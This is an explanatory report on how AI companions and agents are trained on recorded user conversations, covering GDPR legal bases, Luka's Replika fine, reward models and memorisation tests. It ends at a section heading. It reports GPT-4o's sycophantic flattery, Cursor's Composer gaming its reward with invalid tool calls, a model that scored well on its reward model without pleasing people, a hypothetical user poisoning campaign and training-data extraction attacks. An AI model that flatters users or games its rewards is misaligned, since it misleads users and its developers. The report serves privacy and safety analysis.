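# Training AI agents on recorded conversations with their users: consent, data-protection limits and safeguards

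## Recorded conversations with AI agents and the legal terms that apply to them

An AI agent is an AI system that converses with a person or acts for them, such as a shop's chatbot or an assistant connected to someone's email. Companies that run agents keep records of the conversations, and some use part of those records to train later versions of the agent, so what one person says can change how it answers everyone. Six large US developers train on chats by default. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes in *Generative AI and the EUDPR* (2025), its guidance for the EU's own institutions, that some systems, once in use, refine their models on what users type in.

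An avatar is an agent with a name, a personality and often a voice, face or body. A companion is an avatar or chatbot that its maker offers for friendship, romance or emotional support. Users of Replika, a companion from the US company Luka, choose whether it will be a friend, therapist, romantic partner or mentor. In Chai, another companion app, people talk to characters that the company or other users have created.

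### What providers record

Interaction data means everything a provider records when a person uses an agent: words, voice, video, files, ratings, retries and timing. For *Bowling with ChatGPT*, Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) recruited 300 people who requested their ChatGPT histories under the EU's right of access and then donated them. The files a user can request contain the messages in both directions, with the time and the model used, plus the user's ratings of answers, any conversations shared with others, uploaded documents and images, and a profile with name, email address and phone number (which the researchers chose not to collect). On average, the donors had been active for about two years and had about 2,750 exchanges each.

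A recording of speech contains the user's voice as well as their words. In *Building a Chatbot*, Kelli, Tavast and Lindén (2022) treat a voice sample as personal data unless a developer transforms it so that it no longer depends on the speaker, and even then the words may identify the speaker. A microphone also picks up anyone else in the room.

Replika's *Privacy Policy* gives a fair idea of what images and video a companion app keeps. Luka, which runs the app, keeps users' photos, videos and voice messages for 12 months and their text messages for 24. It keeps media longer if the user has saved them to the avatar's memories or diary. Data on the head and face movements used for its augmented-reality features stays on the phone.

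### Why people tell an avatar more

Unlike a search box, an avatar replies to users and asks them questions. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) gives an idea of how much this format affects what people disclose, although it compares chatbots with a form rather than a search engine. Of the 50 people given the form, 12 gave personal information, compared with 39 of 40 and 40 of 43 for the study's two most successful chatbots, whose users also gave more detail. Both chatbots were maliciously designed to extract personal information, so the gap is presumably closer to an upper limit than to what an ordinary companion achieves.

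Ordinary companions share some of these features, though. The experiments reviewed in *Dynamic In-Group Persona Generation for Enhancing Human-AI Rapport* (2026) found that people disclose more after an agent discloses something about itself, at least when the disclosure fits the conversation. A companion with an invented life story has many details it can share. *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025) also points to users' feelings of anonymity and freedom from judgement as reasons they disclose. One student in *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) had typed fears into ChatGPT that would be "hard for me to even share with a close friend".

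The donated histories show a similar pattern. Karnam and colleagues had a language model label each exchange by the role the user gave ChatGPT. When users treated it as a companion, over 35% of exchanges contained personal data, compared with 18 to 20% when they used it as an assistant or adviser. Companion exchanges made up 35.2% of audio exchanges and 13.7% of the rest. These findings are limited because the donors were heavy users (at least 100 conversations each) and the model's labels for personal data were correct about 79% of the time. People with something on their mind may also prefer to speak, in which case the use of voice isn't what makes them confide.

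### An invented case

Mara, an invented user, talks by voice with a companion avatar for six months. She describes her panic attacks and her brother Jon's debts. The provider then wants to train its next model on the recordings.

The people in the histories that Karnam and colleagues collected are fictional, but the subjects are everyday ones. Health came up in 11.7% of exchanges and family or friends in 12.8%.

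### Whose data they are, and who answers for them

The main law discussed here is the EU's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR. It also applies to companies outside the EU that offer services to people inside it, which allowed an Italian authority to fine Luka, a company in San Francisco.

Article 4 of the GDPR defines personal data as any information relating to a natural person who is identified or can be identified, even indirectly. The European Commission adds that separate pieces of information count as personal data if together they can identify someone, and that replacing names with codes doesn't change this if the replacement can be reversed. Data fall outside the law only if they are irreversibly anonymised. Information in Mara's recordings can therefore be personal data about Jon as well as about her, even though he didn't speak. Some personal data, including anything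 about health, also belong to the special categories, which the GDPR protects most strictly.

In the GDPR, "processing" means doing anything with personal data, including recording a conversation, storing it or training a model on it.

The controller is whoever decides why and how to process the data. A processor acts only on a controller's instructions. Luka, for example, names itself as controller in Replika's policy and passes conversation data to outside companies whose AI models generate some of the replies. Their contracts forbid these companies to train their own models on the data. A supplier that did so anyway would be processing the data for its own purpose and, to that extent, acting as a controller. The EDPS similarly says that an organisation that decides to build a training set from data it has collected on its own account may be a controller for that reason alone. In Mara's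 case, the provider makes that decision.

Supervisory authorities are the public bodies that enforce data-protection law. Italy's is the Garante, and Ireland's is the Data Protection Commission, which is the lead authority for several global technology companies. In November 2026, Belgium's Autorité de protection des données ordered a chatbot app to change how it trains on sensitive chats (*L'APD ordonne à une application « Chatbot » de se conformer au RGPD*).

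### The six legal bases

A controller may process personal data only if it has a legal basis, meaning at least one of the six grounds in Article 6, which Fraunhofer FOKUS's *GDPR Article 6* sets out in a single passage:

- Consent covers a use to which the person has freely and knowingly agreed, and the person can take it back.
- Contract covers a use that the controller needs in order to perform a contract with that person.
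- Legal obligation covers what some other law compels the controller to do, such as keeping invoices for the tax office.
- Vital interests cover emergencies, such as a hospital looking up an unconscious patient.
- Public task covers work in the public interest or under official authority, which mostly means public bodies.
- Legitimate interest covers a use that the controller needs for some lawful interest, provided that the person's own interests and rights do not override it.

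The legal bases that matter for AI companions are contract, consent and legitimate interest. Contract is the usual basis for the conversation itself. It is a poor fit for training because the EU's Court of Justice accepts it only where the processing is "objectively indispensable" to the contract's purpose, in a passage quoted in SAICC's *Companionship without privacy*. *Designing and Developing AI Technologies*, a training text for data-protection professionals, concludes more generally that a developer who wants personal data for large-scale AI will usually have to rely on consent or legitimate interest.

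### Four uses of one recording

Kelli and colleagues report that the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national data-protection authorities, divided voice assistants' uses of data into executing requests, improving the model, identifying speakers by their voice, and profiling people for personalised content or advertising. For AI companions, memory should be a separate category, and the most useful division is between immediate replies, memory, training and advertising.

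The simplest use of a conversation is to answer the user in the moment. When Mara describes a panic attack, the model processes the last few messages to produce a reply. The service can't work without this step, so the EDPB's draft guidelines named contract as the legal basis for carrying out a user's commands, according to Lexgo's *New EDPB guidelines on virtual voice assistants*.

Memory consists of stored notes or past conversations that the agent looks up for one user. If the avatar asks Mara in the fourth month about an attack she mentioned in the third, the detail came from memory. The model's weights, the internal numbers that determine its answers, have not changed. People disagree about the legal basis for memory. Luka relies on contract. Kelli and colleagues hold that keeping earlier utterances needs its own basis and suggest consent or legitimate interest, while SAICC argues that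 Luka could offer a chatbot without personalisation, so personalisation is hardly indispensable. That objection would be strong against a shop's chatbot but seems weaker against a companion, since being remembered is a good part of what the customer wants.

Training does change the weights. Later answers to everyone may then differ, including answers to people who have never heard of Mara.

Providers can use what they know about people to choose which advertisements to show them, or to measure whether an advertisement worked. A lender, for example, might well pay to reach a household with debts. Luka promises never to use conversations for advertising, but it shares device, usage and purchase data with advertising partners if users in Europe consent.

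Replika's policy and Chai's *Privacy Policy* (2026) show how two companies match these uses to legal bases:

| Use | Replika | Chai |
|---|---|---|
| Answering now | Contract | Contract |
| Memory for that user | Contract | No separate entry |
| Training for everyone | Legitimate interest, on small portions of chats that Luka first anonymises | Legitimate interest, after the company removes personal identifiers |
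| Advertising | No use of conversations; consent in Europe for sharing other data | Consent for sending advertisements; legitimate interest for measuring campaigns |

These are the companies' own positions, and a basis does not become valid because a company has written it down.

Each use of a recording is considered separately, even though the recording is the same, mainly because every legal basis except consent depends on whether the data are "necessary" for a particular purpose. Mara's words are plainly necessary for replying to her, but the provider would have to show separately that they are necessary for building next year's model. Consent also depends on the use, since a person can be glad of the avatar's memory and still refuse the training. Article 5 requires controllers to collect data for specified purposes.

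On 4 December 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission announced in its *DPC statement on AI agents* (2026) that several companies had dropped plans to train models on private messages that their agents can access. These commitments concern training. The Commission is still assessing other questions about the agents, and it has not banned people from connecting an agent to their email.

The Replika case involved a company that did not keep the different uses of conversations separate. In its *Provvedimento del 10 aprile 2025* (2025), the Italian authority, the Garante, examined the service as it stood on 2 February 2023. Luka, Replika's developer, had told the investigators that it processed chats for two purposes: replying to the user ("Chatbot Interaction"), on the legal basis of contract, and fine-tuning the language model ("Model Development"), on the basis of legitimate interest. For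 fine-tuning, Luka used users' reactions (such as "like" or "offensive"), their satisfaction ratings, and snippets of conversation that gave context for these signals. It removed names and other identifiers and shuffled the snippets.

Luka also maintained that it used no personal data for model development. This seems inconsistent with its claim to a legal basis, since only the use of personal data requires one. The two statements may be compatible if Luka meant the legal basis to cover removing personal data from the conversations, which is itself a use of personal data.

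None of this was in the privacy policy at the time. The policy mentioned contract and consent without tying either to a particular operation, and it gave no legal basis for developing the model. The Garante treated that as an infringement in its own right and fined Luka €5 million for this and other failings, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Data protection authority fined Replika chatbot provider Luka EUR 5 million*. The decision is under appeal. The Garante did not rule on whether the legal bases Luka claimed were valid. It reserved the right to examine the legal bases for the system's whole life cycle, including training, in a separate proceeding, according to the EDPB's news item *AI: the Italian Supervisory Authority fines company behind chatbot "Replika"*.

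## How recorded conversations are used to train an agent

The Replika decision only outlines how Luka trained its model, but Meta has published much more about its own practice. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters that people create and talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Later versions were trained partly on people's conversations with earlier ones. The aim was to increase engagement, meaning how often people used the characters and how much they used them each time.

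Suppose that in the fourth month Mara tells her avatar about a panic attack she had after Jon phoned about his debts. The avatar answers with a list of six breathing exercises. Mara says, "Please, no lists. Just talk to me."

### From the log to the training set

The provider first stores the exchange: the recording, a transcript, the avatar's list and Mara's complaint. Whether it then trains on them often depends on a setting. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the policies of six US developers for *User Privacy and Large Language Models* and found that most required users to opt out to avoid training, and that others offered no opt-out. Developers could also train on uploaded files and on health or biometric information from the chats.

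According to *How your data is used to improve model performance*, OpenAI may train on a whole conversation if the user gives feedback on an answer in it, even if that user has opted out of training. If Mara gave the breathing exercises a thumbs-down, a company with this rule could train on everything she had said about Jon in the same conversation.

Meta's characters generate far more conversation than the company can train on, so its pipeline next selects a subset in three phases. Filters first remove material that fails privacy and safety checks. The system then turns each prompt into a list of numbers representing its meaning and drops prompts whose numbers are very close to those of others. Finally, it adjusts the mix so that at least 10% of the samples are the opening turn of a conversation and no single character supplies more than 3%. The team also monitors language, region, conversation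 length, difficulty and what the user was trying to do.

The way prompts are selected affects how many intimate conversations end up in training. For one stage, Nie and colleagues wanted prompts that the model handled badly. The standard approach is to pick those where the model's replies get the lowest average scores, but they found that this over-represented role-play and romantic conversations by a factor of four, because long conversations get lower scores regardless of difficulty. They switched to prompts where the scores of several candidate replies varied most.

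The provider also removes identifiers. Meta runs automated checks for high-risk identifiers before conversations reach reviewers or are used in training, and says it aims to let no identifying information through. OpenAI says only that it takes steps to "reduce the amount of personal information" in its training data. In Mara's case, a filter might well delete the name Jon but leave in the details that a woman has panic attacks and her brother is in debt.

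OpenAI deletes a chat from its systems within 30 days of the user clearing it, unless it has already de-identified the chat and separated it from the account, or must keep it for security or legal reasons. If Mara's provider had the same rule, it could keep her conversation if it had taken those steps before she deleted it.

### The people who read the chats

People may read the conversations that remain after filtering. Cox (2026), in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, reported from leaked internal documents that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT prompts, sometimes with the whole conversation, and rate the replies. According to Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Has Hundreds of Contractors Reading Your ChatGPT Chats Under 'Project Lily'* (2026), the contractors check whether a reply answers the question and look for condescension, emojis, flattery and "AI-speak". They also mark down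 replies in which the chatbot pretends to have a human life, with phrases such as "as a chef, I like to...".

The reviewers don't see usernames. However, they can see a summary of the user's memories above the prompt, which sometimes indicates what the person has used ChatGPT for before and where they may live (Constantin, 2026, *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations*). This undermines the separation between memory and training. If Mara asks her avatar for a pasta recipe, a reviewer rating the recipe could learn about the panic attacks from the summary.

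OpenAI says it first runs a filter to remove personal information. According to Constantin, OpenAI acknowledges on its page about the filter that the filter can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. The company also told 404 Media, which broke the story, that sensitive details can get through.

A person who works with the prompts told Cox that they didn't think users knew humans might read their chats. 404 Media asked OpenAI where it tells users this, but the company did not answer until after the story had appeared, when it pointed to a help page. OpenAI's help page on consumer data now says that authorised staff and service providers may access content to improve the models, unless the user has opted out. It also asks people not to enter sensitive information that they "would not want reviewed or used", which is a lot to ask of someone who uses the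 chatbot as a therapist.

Other companies, like OpenAI, have people review users' conversations. Anthropic confirmed that it uses human review for users who have switched the relevant setting on, and Google's Gemini displays a notice that humans review some saved chats. A Meta spokesperson told Fortune (2025) that the company limits the personal information its contractors see, but that contractors who work on personalising its AI may access some of it.

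Meta's paper describes most clearly what reviewers contribute. Reviewers see the character's description, the conversation so far and one or more possible replies. They may answer set questions, such as whether the model refused a harmless request or used a stock phrase, choose the more engaging of two replies, or rewrite a bad one. Some also chat with the characters and rate the replies as they go, which produces training data without using any user's conversation.

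### Four ways to learn from an exchange

The simplest training signal is a good reply for the model to imitate. In supervised fine-tuning, the provider adjusts the model's weights so that each word of a chosen reply becomes more likely in that context. A reviewer might rewrite the avatar's answer to Mara as two warm sentences and a question, and the model would learn to write similar replies.

Meta also automates this. Its system takes a real prompt, has a model write several new replies, scores them with another model, and keeps the best one if its score is above a set threshold. Mara's words would then supply only the context, and the agent would be trained to imitate a machine-written reply. This doesn't settle whether the trained weights retain any of her words.

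A second kind of signal is a preference pair, which is two replies to the same message with one marked as better. Training makes the better reply more likely relative to the worse one. Pairs can come from reviewers or from users who ask the agent to try again. In *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025) used a language model to sort the user messages in WildChat, a public collection of over a million ChatGPT conversations. In 26.51% of messages, the user was trying again with some feedback, and in another 4.77% they repeated the request without any. Only 1.25% contained praise. People seem to tell a chatbot what it got wrong far more often than what it got right, so complaints provide more training signal than praise.

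Jin and colleagues then asked a model to revise each unsatisfactory reply in light of the user's complaint. They labelled the revision as preferred and the original as rejected, and discarded the pair if a scoring model rated the revision lower. In Mara's exchange, the list of exercises would be the rejected reply and a version without a list the preferred one. Jin and colleagues also summarised each user's history into a "persona" describing that person's preferences and used it in training. A provider that copied this method would add a short profile of Mara to its training data alongside her messages.

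A third method trains a separate model, called a reward model, to predict which replies people prefer. Meta's main version gives each reply y to a conversation x a numerical score r(x, y). For a preferred reply y⁺ and a rejected reply y⁻, its training minimises

loss = −log σ(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᶻ).

The function σ turns the difference between two scores into a probability. If the preferred reply scores 2 and the rejected one scores 1, the reward model gives a probability of about 73% that the first is the preferred reply, and further training raises this probability. The reward model can then score any number of new replies that no human has read. In reinforcement learning, the agent writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. A provider that uses this method has two models that have learned from Mara's conversation,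 the reward model and the agent.

The quality of a reward model is limited by the judgements it is trained on, and those are noisy. Meta had three reviewers judge the same pairs. When all three agreed, its trained reward models of this type matched their verdict about 71% of the time. The models matched a randomly chosen reviewer only 59 to 60% of the time.

Meta also trained models to predict users' behaviour, including whether they would react with a thumbs-up, thumbs-down or heart, and whether they would continue the conversation within ten minutes. Even if Mara doesn't rate the avatar's reply, the system can treat it as a success if she keeps talking.

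### Learning from the user's next message

The fourth method uses what the person says next, without ratings, reviewers or a reward model. Its basic idea predates current models. Kongsilp recounts in *Learning through Discernment* (2026) that Hancock and colleagues built a chatbot in 2019 that extracted new training examples from its own conversations, and that later chatbots learned from feedback their developers gathered after release. Meta designed BlenderBot 3 (2022) to keep learning from the public in this way.

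Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, start from the observation that a model can often correct a reply once it has seen the user's reaction. They take the conversation so far (x), the agent's reply (y) and the user's next message (o). The model then calculates how likely it would have been to write each piece of its reply, first given x alone and then given x together with o, which the prompt presents as a future message that should guide the answer. These pieces, or tokens, are words or parts of words. The learning signal for token i is

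Aᵢ = log P(yᵢ | x, o, earlier tokens) − log P(yᵢ | x, earlier tokens).

Training reinforces a token if the user's reaction makes it more likely in hindsight (Aᵢ is positive) and suppresses it if the reaction makes it less likely.

In one example, a user asks for a YES or NO answer to whether water is wet. The model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user objects that they wanted only YES or NO. Suppose (these numbers are invented) that the objection raises the probability of "YES" from 0.5 to 0.9 and cuts the probability of continuing with a comma from 0.6 to 0.03. The signals are then about +0.6 and −3.0, so the model learns to keep the answer and drop the rest. An ordinary thumbs-down would have counted against the whole reply.

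The same model is both teacher and student, which is why they call the method self-distillation. They show that using Aᵢ in this way is equivalent, on average, to moving the model's ordinary predictions towards its hindsight predictions. If the next message is unrelated to the reply, as when a user asks for an email and then asks an arithmetic question, the signal is close to zero and the model barely changes.

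For their main test, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a subset of WildChat selected for signs of user feedback. They dropped conversations with no follow-up, which left 14,000 conversations and about 50,000 examples. They trained four small models, with 4 to 8 billion weights each, and compared each model's performance before and after training. They also trained one model to imitate the logged replies, and another on 14,000 randomly chosen WildChat conversations.

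| Model and training | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | ArenaHard-v2, hard prompts | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, next message | 37.9 → 46.1 | 81.9 → 83.2 | 9.0 → 7.8 | 58.1 → 58.0 |
| Qwen3-8B, next message | 49.3 → 51.9 | 83.9 → 85.0 | 14.0 → 15.5 | 62.5 → 63.3 |
| Olmo3-7B-SFT, next message | 34.3 → 35.2 | 80.2 → 80.6 | 2.4 → 2.4 | 23.7 → 24.0 |
| Olmo3-7B-DPO, next message | 50.4 → 51.8 | 80.2 → 80.4 | 1.7 → 2.0 | 28.4 → 28.7 |
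| Qwen3-8B, next message, random chats | 49.3 → 50.7 | 83.9 → 84.5 | 14.0 → 13.4 | 62.5 → 62.4 |
| Qwen3-4B, imitating logged replies | 37.9 → 18.9 | 81.9 → 73.2 | 9.0 → 3.1 | 58.1 → 51.2 |

AlpacaEval measures how often a judging model prefers a model's reply over a reference answer. IFEval tests whether models follow instructions, and MMLU-Pro tests their knowledge. ArenaHard uses hard prompts that cover maths and coding.

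These gains are modest, apart from Qwen3-4B's 8-point rise on AlpacaEval, and that model got slightly worse at maths and coding. Still, the raw conversations helped even though nobody had labelled them. The imitation result is a weak comparison because many of the logged replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo, an older model that did worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests. A reward model or preference pairs built from the same 14,000 conversations would have been a more informative baseline.

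The method can also adapt a model to one person. In tests with simulated users who had fixed tastes, such as a preference for short and casual answers, a judging model preferred the adapted model's replies over 85% of the time after 50 interactions and over 95% after 200. When a simulated user's tastes were reversed, the model adapted to the new ones. This blurs the distinction between memory and training. If the provider kept an adapted copy of the model just for Mara, that copy would serve as a memory of her preferences, but it would store them in its weights instead of in notes that someone could read and delete.

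### Testing, release and the next round

A new version has to pass tests before everyone gets it. Meta compares the new version's replies with the old version's using automated measures. Before the public launch in July 2024, it also used human judges. It then runs an A/B test, in which randomly chosen users get the new model while others keep the current one, typically with 10% of traffic in each group for a week. Seven of the eight versions Meta released after the launch increased engagement, by up to 8.8% on its measure of how often people chatted and 19.4% on its measure of how much they chatted.

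Version 12 was the exception. On prompts from users, Meta's reward model scored its replies higher than the previous version's 70.7% of the time, which was unusually high, but on prompts from internal testers the figure was only 43.7%. Engagement depth fell by 2.9%. The training had produced replies that scored well on the reward model but did not please people, so the team now treats a win rate above 65% as a warning.

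Once a version is released, developers use its conversations to train the next one. For Cursor's coding agent, Composer, this cycle can take five hours. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how the company collects billions of tokens from people's use of the agent, converts their reactions into rewards, updates the weights, runs its tests and releases the result. In A/B tests with Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in users' code rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and response time fell by 10.3%.

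Training happens this quickly because feedback is most useful when it concerns the current model's own behaviour, but this leaves users little time to change their minds. If Mara's provider worked this quickly, she could confide something in the evening and decide the next morning that she didn't want it used, but other people might already be using a model trained on it.

Real users also expose badly designed rewards. Cursor at first discarded examples in which Composer made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. Composer learned to make invalid calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because these calls never earned it a bad score. Later it began asking clarifying questions to avoid risky edits, because the reward carried no penalty for code it hadn't written. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with when real people are trying to get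 work done. That is plausible for code, because users can see whether it runs, but a person looking for comfort from an AI companion has no comparable check.

### How much real conversations add

Instead of using real users' conversations, providers could pay people to chat with the agent or have one model play the user. The legal test of necessity depends partly on how much worse these substitutes are. The available evidence on this is less direct than a clean experiment, which would train two identical models, one on real conversations and the other on the same number of paid or synthetic ones.

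Real users ask about a wider range of things than the requests in two widely used datasets of human-rated replies cover, though the gap with one of them, HelpSteer2, is small. Jin and colleagues took 500 requests from each of these datasets and 500 from WildChat, which contains real users' conversations, and measured how far apart in meaning the requests in each set were. WildChat scored 0.865, compared with 0.848 for HelpSteer2 and 0.751 for HH-RLHF.

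Recent conversations are also more useful for training than old ones. Meta trained the same model on prompts users sent to its latest version and, separately, on prompts sent to earlier versions. Training on the recent prompts led to 10.6% higher engagement depth and 1.6% higher engagement breadth. This suggests why a company would want to keep collecting conversations rather than collect them once. Both sets came from real users, so the result doesn't show that real prompts are better than paid ones.

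Users are also hard to simulate. Jackson and colleagues say it is much easier to simulate a programmer's computer than the programmer. In *Flipping the Dialogue*, Naous, Laban and colleagues (2025) found that models trained as assistants simulate users poorly, and that better assistants do it worse. When they used models trained to behave like users instead, GPT-4o's score on simulated coding and maths conversations dropped from 74.6% to 57.4%. Agents tested only against polite, articulate simulated users will therefore look better than they are. Their results suggest that simulators can improve, but making one realistic presumably takes real conversations too.

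However, several results suggest that providers could use fewer real conversations, or none for some skills. Jin and colleagues had no suitable real conversations for maths, so they simulated users who pointed out errors without correcting them. Average accuracy on four reasoning tests rose from 26.5 to 31.8. Cursor attributes the improvements in its later Composer 2.5 to more training, more complex generated tasks and new learning methods. WildFeedback, which keeps roughly 3% of WildChat, produced better results than the same number of randomly chosen conversations, so most recorded chats probably add little.

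Meta took many of its prompts from users but relied mainly on trained annotators to judge the replies, because it found users' own reactions too noisy. Real conversations therefore seem most valuable for showing how people phrase things and what they bring up. These are also the areas where a companion differs most from a maths tutor. None of these results measures how much worse a companion would be if its maker used only conversations from paid volunteers.

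### When users teach the wrong lesson

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o that made ChatGPT markedly more sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (OpenAI, 2025) traces the problem partly to a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes this and other changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. An earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

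The testing failed for much the same reason. Users in the A/B test liked the new model, and none of OpenAI's pre-release tests checked for sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI launched it anyway because of the users' reactions. If people reward flattery during training, they will probably reward it in an A/B test too, so an A/B test can't be relied on to catch sycophancy that training has introduced.

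Meta found the same pattern in its own ratings. Users tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when the character was thanking them or wishing them good night, so a model trained to predict ratings learned to favour that kind of talk. Users also tended to leave a useful clarifying question unrated and reward the answer that followed. Meta therefore used these predictions only to help rank candidate replies, not to train its agent directly.

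Politeness causes a related problem. Kongsilp trained small models every night on the previous day's work with simulated users. In one experiment, the simulated customers couldn't see whether the agent had completed their task. A separate model read their reactions correctly, but 80% of the attempts it selected for training were failures for which the customer had thanked the agent. The figure depends on how the customers were simulated, but real people often can't tell whether an agent has succeeded either. If the avatar gives Mara kind but mistaken advice about Jon's debts, she will probably thank it, and nothing in the recording will reveal the mistake.

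All of these users were sincere, but others might try to change the model on purpose, which is known as poisoning. Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could exploit continual updates to steer a model towards unsafe or manipulative behaviour, and that their method "does not by itself distinguish between benign and adversarial learning signals". They didn't test such an attack, but a group could, for example, answer every refusal with "stop lecturing me and just tell me", and each message would make the words of the refusal less likely.

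It is unclear how many accounts this would take at a large provider. Meta's 3% cap on any one character would limit a campaign run through a single character, but Meta introduced the cap for balance, and the main constraints it lists don't include a cap per user. Reviewers and A/B tests would probably catch a crude attempt, but a campaign on a subject that few other people raise would be harder to spot in average engagement figures. Removing identifiers may make detection harder still, because a provider that has separated chats from accounts, or shuffled them as Luka did, can't easily tell that a thousand similar complaints came from the same five people.

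## Whether a trained model still contains personal data

Mara's recordings are personal data for as long as the provider can link them to her. It is less clear whether a model trained on them also contains personal data. If its weights contain personal data about Mara or Jon, storing, copying and selling the model are all processing, and the provider needs a legal basis for each. If they don't, the GDPR covers the recordings, the training and anything the agent later says about an identifiable person, but not the model itself.

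### Memorisation, extraction and membership inference

A model has memorised a training passage if it has stored the passage closely enough to reproduce it. For example, a model that completes "My brother Jon owes" with the right sum and lender has memorised something, whereas a model that has learned that people often describe panic attacks as a tight chest has learned a general pattern.

Extraction means getting a memorised passage back out of a model. The usual test is to give the model the first part of a training passage and check whether it writes the rest. *Memorization in Fine-Tuned Large Language Models* (2025) defines memorisation in roughly this way, but also gives an alternative definition, counterfactual memorisation, which compares a model trained with a passage to one trained without it. The comparison matters because a model can complete a passage correctly by guessing.

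Tests can also miss personal data that a model still contains. *The Model's Language Matters* (2025) warns that searching only for exact copies misses imperfect ones and can falsely suggest that nothing can be extracted. If an agent told a stranger about Jon's debts in slightly different words from Mara's, this kind of test would still pass it.

Membership inference is an attempt to find out whether a particular record was in the training set. The tester already has the record and checks whether the model assigns it a higher probability than similar records it never trained on. This can be harmful even if the model never outputs any of the record's text. If the maker of an AI companion trained a model only on conversations with users who have anxiety, showing that Mara's conversation was in the training set would reveal that she has anxiety.

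Carlini and colleagues recovered personal details from GPT-2 in 2021, and in 2023 Nasr and colleagues extracted training text from ChatGPT by telling it to repeat the word "poem" endlessly. *Retracing the Past* (2025) reports verbatim extraction rates of up to 22.2% from Llama 2, with no knowledge of its training data, and up to 18.8% from a version of Llama 3 tuned to follow instructions. These attacks show that a model can still contain memorized training text after it has been tuned to act as a chatbot, but they don't show how much it retains from users' conversations.

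### Measuring a secret's exposure

Carlini and colleagues introduced a measure called exposure in 2019. The tester lists every possible value of a secret, sorts the list by the probability the model gives each one, and finds the rank of the true value. Then

exposure = log₂(number of possible secrets) − log₂(rank of the true secret).

Suppose Mara once read out a six-digit door code. There are 1,000,000 possible codes, and log₂ 1,000,000 is about 19.9. If the model ranks her code first, the second term is log₂ 1 = 0, so the exposure is about 19.9 bits, the highest possible. If it ranks her code 1,000th, the exposure is about 10 bits. Each extra bit halves the number of guesses someone would need if they tried the codes in the model's order. A model that had never seen the code could rank it highly by luck, but the chance of an exposure of 10 bits or more would be about one in a thousand.

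The agent may still be unlikely to output a code with high exposure, even if that code is the most probable of a million candidates.

The measure suits secrets with a fixed format. These also seem to be among the easiest to extract; *A Survey on Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses for Large Language Models* (2025) singles out email addresses and phone numbers. There is no complete list of alternatives to Mara's account of her panic attacks, so a tester would have to invent decoys, and the result would depend partly on how plausible they were.

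### What fine-tuned models give back

In the experiment closest to Mara's case, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 7-billion-weight Llama 2 model on 8,438 conversations in which people booked restaurants, trains and similar services (*Extracting Training Dialogue Data from Large Language Model based Task Bots*). The model learned to write a running summary of what the user wanted, such as an expensive restaurant and then a train from Cambridge to London for two.

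Zhang and colleagues then asked the agent for summaries without showing it any conversation. They drew 10,000 samples with each of several methods, ranked the samples by how likely they were to come from the training data, and kept the top 100. At best, 26% of the complete summaries and 67% of the individual values in them matched the training data. When the researchers supplied the beginning of a real summary, the best results rose to over 70% for complete summaries and 100% for individual values.

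These percentages probably overstate the danger to someone like Mara. A summary counted as a match if it was part of any summary in the training data, so even "train, Friday, two people", which is easy to guess, would count. The attack also requires the probabilities the agent assigns to its words, which some services hide. Still, a provider that trained its companion to write memory notes about users would be teaching it to produce very similar summaries, except that they would mention panic attacks and debts instead of train times.

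Zhang and colleagues assume that such an agent doesn't memorise users' messages, because it learns to write summaries and replies and uses the messages only as context. If so, Mara's words would be fairly safe when the provider trains only on the avatar's side of the conversation. Szep, Marin Ruiz and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of assumption on hospital records in *Unintended Memorization of Sensitive Information in Fine-Tuned Language Models*. They trained models to write follow-up plans from 26,306 German discharge summaries, so that patients' names appeared in the text the models read but not in the text they learned to write.

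They then gave each model the 50 tokens that came before a name, plus the name's first letter, and let it continue. The table shows how often the model produced the correct name, and how often it produced any name from the records, before and after fine-tuning.

| Model | Correct name | Any name from the records |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 25 → 91 | 9,638 → 11,754 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 40 → 57 | 9,112 → 13,920 |
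| Llama 3.1 8B | 83 → 48 | 8,379 → 7,564 |
| Gemma 3 1B | 16 → 21 | 4,885 → 7,143 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 38 → 24 | 2,338 → 5,925 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 → 70 | 8,934 → 6,292 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 15 → 47 | 10,633 → 11,650 |

The records are private, so before fine-tuning the models presumably got names right by guessing common ones or using clues in the prompt. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) cites earlier warnings that such clues can inflate estimates of memorisation. Fine-tuning raised both counts in the smallest models and lowered both in the two largest. Even the rise from 25 to 91 in the smallest Llama model involved only 15 different names, the same number as before fine-tuning.

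However, fine-tuning made the models much more confident about the names in the records. This suggests that text used only as context can leave a trace, though the trace was often too weak for anyone to recover a name. If the provider trained only on the replies, most of what Mara said probably also left a trace too weak for anyone to recover it.

### Repetition, model size and training stage

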